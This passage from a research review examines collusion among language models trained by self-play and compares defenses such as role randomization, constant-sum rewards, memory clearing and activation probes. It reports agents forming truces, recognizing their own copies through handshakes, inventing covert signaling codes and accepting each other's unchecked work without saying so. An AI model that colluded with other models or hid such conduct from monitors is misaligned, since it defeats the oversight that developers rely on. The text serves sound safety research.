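This method makes agents less dependent on their partners, but it wouldn't necessarily end a truce. In the single debate, a debater's better action doesn't depend on what the opponent does under either kind of credit, so a cautious debater should still attack with own-reward credit and hold back with joint credit. Caution matters more in a repeated game, where a truce is worthwhile only if the opponent keeps to it, so an adversary that might break the truce makes it less attractive.

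### What varied opponents can miss

Opponents can differ in many ways and still share a weakness. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models, so attacker and defenders may have inherited the same conventions and weaknesses. AlphaStar's league had the same limitation to some degree, because its exploiters were reset to a model trained on human games. In Hanabi, even agents that cooperated well with partners from other training runs could share a convention produced by their common training recipe. GPT-5.6 also resisted human-written attacks, which is some reassurance, but people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models.

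Learning can also undo the benefit of an unfamiliar opponent. Pricing programs stopped colluding when they met new rivals, but collusion partly returned as they kept learning together. A population whose members all keep learning from each other could likewise learn to collude as a group. Frozen opponents can't adapt, but a learner may eventually memorize their weaknesses.

An attacker can also use varied attacks while colluding with the defender. Suppose a defender has ten kinds of weakness and its attacker divides its attempts equally among nine of them. The attacker would score 95 percent of the maximum on entropy, a common measure of variety, without ever trying the tenth. This could be collusion if both players earned more reward by leaving that weakness alone, and the entropy score would hardly reveal it. Training a new attacker against the frozen defender would be a better test, especially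 if the new attacker came from a different developer's model.

### What diversity costs

Population methods need much more computing than self-play. With *K* policies for each of *n* players, the reward table in Lanctot and colleagues' original method has *Kⁿ* entries, so ten policies each means 100 entries for two players and 1,000 for three. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialized chips, and created almost 900 players. Testing every pair would have taken more than 400,000 matchups. GPT-Red used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest documented safety training run at the time.

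In Qu and colleagues' cooking game, a population method called fictitious co-play used much more computing than their own method and did much worse. Varied training can also reduce performance with familiar partners. In a game where two agents had to reach their destinations, Lanctot and colleagues' population method lowered the score of pairs that had trained together from 108.73 to 90.15, although these agents had hardly depended on their partners before.

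Training against an adversary can also be unstable. If the adversary may do anything, the learner can become so cautious that it performs badly with ordinary partners, so Qu and colleagues make their adversary stay close to the real partner. Using a few frozen models from other developers would take less compute than training a population, because frozen models need no training. If the penalty for attacking is small, even occasional games against them could make it unprofitable to be lenient with everyone, but the model could still learn a handshake that lets it recognize its copies and spare them.

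## Do role randomization and other changes to the training game help?

Training against varied opponents is expensive, so a developer may prefer to keep training a model against copies of itself and change the game instead. The most obvious change is role randomization, in which the training program assigns roles or sides at random before each episode. This does little to prevent collusion, and it can even make a truce more attractive if the total reward can rise. Changing the rewards works better.

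### What role randomization is meant to stop

If a developer trains two sibling models and the first always attacks the second, the pair may adapt to each other's habits, as the pricing programs did. They may also settle on a convention tied to their roles, such as an opening phrase that signals what the attacker should leave alone. Because each model practices only one role, a strong attacker may end up facing a weak defender.

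Randomly swapping the roles forces each model to learn both. It is less reliable at preventing conventions between them, because the prompt tells each model its role, and the pair could learn one convention for each assignment of roles. If the players share all their weights and have no memory, swapping has no effect, because the game is the same whichever copy takes each role and the shared model already learns both.

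A habit can also belong to a role rather than to the agent that plays it. In *ExRole* (2026), teams of agents answered questions together, and the researchers reassigned the roles after training. Each role's pattern of actions changed little when a different agent took over the role. The average difference between roles was 48 to 60 times as large as that change. If leniency came with the reviewer's role, swapping the reviewers wouldn't remove it. But these agents were cooperating, and the researchers didn't test whether swapping roles during training would change their habits.

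### How random roles can encourage a truce

A model that is equally likely to play Alice or Bob against its copy expects half of the total reward,

½(*R*_A + *R*_B).

In a constant-sum debate the total is always 1, so the model expects 0.5 whatever it does and gains nothing from a truce. In the debate where attacking costs 0.1, it expects

0.4 + 0.05*p*_A + 0.05*p*_B,

where *p*_A and *p*_B are its probabilities of holding back in each role. This rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as the copies stop attacking.

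Training pushes the model toward the truce only if it credits each role's text with both roles' rewards. If it credits each role's text with only that role's reward, holding back still lowers that reward by 0.3, with or without random roles. But random roles may tempt a programmer to combine the rewards. Since the model plays both roles equally often, it seems natural to average the two rewards in each game and use the result to reinforce everything the model wrote, which amounts to joint credit.

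Random roles can also make a deal possible between players that learn only from their own rewards. Take a game in which only the attacker has a choice:

| | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Attacker holds back** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A permanent attacker would never agree to hold back, however much it valued future episodes, because it would lose 0.2 each time and the defender could give it nothing in return. If the two players swap roles at random, each can benefit from the other holding back. Both average 0.4 if they always attack and 0.5 if they always hold back. Suppose they remember earlier episodes and use grim trigger, meaning that both hold back until one attacks, and then both always attack. The first player to attack gains 0.2 once but loses an average of 0.1 in every later episode, so both will keep holding back if the discount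 factor is at least two-thirds. If the defender gained only as much as the attacker lost by holding back, both would average the same either way and would have no reason to collude.

### Roles, sides and partners

Randomizing which side a player defends is different from randomizing its role. In the training debates used by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues, both players had the same job, and each had to defend an assigned answer. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the debaters argued for the wrong answer half the time. Assigning answers guarantees some disagreement even when both copies would have chosen the same one. It also stops the judge from relying on which debater usually defends the right answer. But it doesn't make holding back less rewarding, and it trains the model to defend falsehoods.

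A developer can also hide which partner a model is facing, so that the model can't attack outsiders while sparing its copies. Of the experiments discussed so far, only Weis and colleagues' tests this change on its own, and hiding the partner's identity helped produce the cooperation that a debate designer would want to avoid.

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of random roles or sides on collusion. The nearest comparison is in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, in which He, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many seats a learner controlled. They trained a small Qwen model on games such as Werewolves, where one team must identify the hidden members of the other. The learner controlled both teams, its whole team, or just one seat, with frozen copies of its starting version as teammates. Unless the learner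 controlled both teams, a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the opposing team.

All three kinds of training raised the win rate against Gemma from 56.7 to about 68 percent within 60 steps. After 180 steps, the single-seat learner won 81.1 percent of these games and the whole-team learner won 80.3 percent. He and colleagues found that single-seat training was the most stable and carried over best to three unfamiliar games, where the learner won 54.4 percent of the time.

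Frozen teammates can't develop a private convention with the learner, which might explain why its skills carried over. But when He and colleagues repeated the single-seat run, the learner won 38.1 percent of the unfamiliar games after 180 steps, slightly less than the 39.7 percent it won before reinforcement learning. The advantage could therefore be due to chance variation between runs.

### Removing what both players can gain

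A more direct approach is to remove the rewards that make a truce worthwhile. Developers often add small terms to a game's reward without checking how they affect the total. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by self-play on games including tic-tac-toe, where a win was worth 2 points. It also gave each player up to 0.5 points per turn for keeping its response short, so four very short responses could earn as much as a win. Each player can collect this bonus without the other's cooperation, but if good play takes longer responses, both would earn more by playing carelessly.

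A developer who needs such a term can keep the total constant by adding one player's penalty to the other's reward. In the debate, an attacker would lose 0.1 and its opponent would gain 0.1. If both attack or both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. The total is always 1, so threats can't sustain a truce and joint credit can't favor a truce. A debater still gains 0.3 by attacking, whatever its opponent does. But each debater now also gains when the other writes more, so it might learn to provoke long replies.

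*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) tested different rewards in the same negotiation game. Self-play greatly improved the models when the rewards were cooperative or partly competitive, but when the rewards were strictly competitive, the models improved little and tended to overfit to their training games. The study didn't measure collusion, but it suggests that removing every shared interest between the players may make self-play less effective.

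Crediting each role only for its own reward takes much less work, because the program already tracks which role wrote each response. It can also work when the total reward isn't constant, as it did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of Pong. However, players that remember each other's behavior may still maintain a truce.

### Separate baselines for each role

Own-reward credit usually comes with a separate baseline for each role. Liu and colleagues update the baseline *b* for role *p* after each game and subtract it from that role's reward *R*:

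*b*ₚ ← α*b*ₚ + (1 − α)*R*ₚ

credit = *R*ₚ − *b*ₚ.

The constant α sets how slowly the baseline changes. Suppose Alice usually earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. With a single baseline of 0.5, Alice's speech gets credit of +0.25 and Bob's gets −0.25 even when both do only as well as usual. With separate baselines, both get zero.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses this method in a game where one player, the spy, sees a degraded version of what the others see. A shared baseline would make the spy look worse simply because it knows less. Yuan and colleagues do something similar by grouping games by role and subtracting each group's average.

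Using separate baselines can help a lot. Without them, Liu and colleagues' models stopped reasoning, and their average scores on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. With them, scores rose from 40 to 47 percent.

But separate baselines don't make a truce less attractive or prevent collapse. *Breaking the Impasse* describes self-play on negotiation games in which almost every game came to end the same way. Each role's reward then equaled its baseline, so the credit was zero and learning stopped. The same would happen to two debaters that never attacked each other, because there would be no successful attack to reinforce.

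When outcomes become too uniform, the paper's remedy raises the baseline for the most common outcome, so that outcome is reinforced less, and lowers the baseline for rare ones. In one negotiation game, a small model trained this way won an average of 32.4 percent of games against three outside models, compared with 16.8 percent under Liu and colleagues' method. The remedy might also restart a debate that had collapsed into draws. However, it depends only on how often each outcome occurs, so it would also penalize Alice if she won nearly every debate because she was right.

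### Memory and the judge

Clearing the players' memories between episodes removes the threat of retaliation that sustains a truce in a repeated game. It also interrupts collusion learned in conversation, although Cahyono's partial wipes usually failed to stop it. A developer would also have to block access to shared files and websites, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Clearing memory can't remove leniency that training has already put into the weights.

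Freezing the judge prevents it from developing a private code with one of the players, but it doesn't stop the players from agreeing on a truce. It also gives them an unchanging target to exploit. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems by itself, and the model it judged soon became better at them. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with Bob's criticism than without it, so a frozen judge depends on real opposition between the players, which a truce would remove.

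### Detecting collusion from activations

Even if these changes don't prevent collusion, a developer might be able to detect it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collusion in models' activations.

They first ran 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chose between two options. In one version of each scenario, two agents had instructions to steer the vote and could plan in private. In the other, all four were honest. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations from the middle of the network. It finds the direction *d* that best separates colluding agents from honest ones and gives each agent the score

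*s* = *z* · *d*,

where *z* is the agent's activations, adjusted to a common scale. A high score means that the agent resembles the colluders in the training data.

Rose and colleagues compared five ways of using the agents' activations to judge the whole group. One takes the highest score of any agent. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, to check whether two agents stand out from the rest. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

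The probes were tested on six new kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews, and on blackjack. In blackjack, one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, in a new code the pair invented before each game. The table shows the chance that a colluding run got a higher probe score than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | New scenarios, best method | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method |
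|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

These results are much better than a monitor got by reading the blackjack conversations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behavior. But the best method differed between models and tasks, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

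False alarms are another difficulty. When the researchers allowed only 1 percent of honest runs to trigger an alarm, the best method caught 38 percent of the colluding runs in the new scenarios. If one run in 100 were collusive, 10,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

All these agents had been told to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on collusion that develops through reward. In the worker-and-reviewer game, agents come to accept each other's work without the required log, and at least one agent did so in 229 of 480 episodes. The best method scored 0.73, another scored 0.64, and the other three were no better than guessing. Reading the agents' explanations would have helped even less, because the agents mentioned the collusion in only 2 of the 229 episodes. Nobody had asked the reviewers to deceive anyone, so they may not have been in the state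 that the probe had learned to recognize.

Methods that look for a few agents that stand apart have a further problem in self-play, because if both copies collude, there is no honest player to compare them with. In a test with eight agents, the performance of the method that compares high and low scores fell from 0.68 to 0.56 on the new scenarios when the number of colluders rose from three to four. A method that examined all the agents' activations together improved slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, and was also the best in the reviewing game. It would be the natural starting point for detecting collusion in self-play, where the developer has access to every player's activations, but no one has yet shown that it works on collusion that training produced.

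### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | What it blocks | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit each role for its own reward** | Joint credit that rewards a truce | Pong players competed with own rewards and cooperated with joint ones | Players that remember each other can still sustain a truce |
| **Keep the total reward constant** | Any gain that two players could share | Proof for two-player games | May make training less productive |
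| **Randomize roles** | One-sided skill and some fixed partnerships | No direct test known | Can encourage a truce if the total reward can rise |
| **Randomize sides** | Copies agreeing because they prefer the same answer | Debate experiments used it but didn't test it separately | Trains the model to defend wrong answers |
| **Hide the partner's identity** | Sparing only copies | One test, in which it increased cooperation | May backfire in repeated games |
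| **Use separate baselines** | Unstable training when roles earn different amounts | Reasoning survived in Liu and colleagues' models | Prevents neither a truce nor collapse |
| **Use separate adapters** | Conflict between the two roles' updates | La Malfa and colleagues measured only a tiny conflict | Adds weights and leaves the incentives unchanged |
| **Clear memory between episodes** | Threats and collusion learned in conversation | Full wipes ended collusion in Cahyono's recorded pairs | Agents lose useful experience and can learn to collude again |
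| **Freeze the judge** | A private code between judge and player | No direct test known | Players can learn to exploit the judge |
| **Vary the opponents** | Leniency toward everyone and reliance on one partner | Attacks became more varied in *GPT-Red* | Needs more computing and may encourage secret handshakes |
| **Shuffle symbols, as in Other-Play** | Conventions based on interchangeable symbols | Hanabi agents scored far better with unfamiliar partners | Ordinary language has few interchangeable symbols |
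| **Reward evidence** | Accepting work without checking it | Collusion fell from 65 to 1 percent of episodes in Luo and colleagues' tests | Needs a rule that a program can check |
| **Filter the tasks** | False agreement on ambiguous tasks | Pu and colleagues' Python runs collapsed only without a filter | Misses tasks that are clear but wrong |
| **Probe activations** | Nothing directly, but can reveal collusion | Near-perfect in blackjack, weak in the reviewing game | Needs access to activations and produces false alarms |
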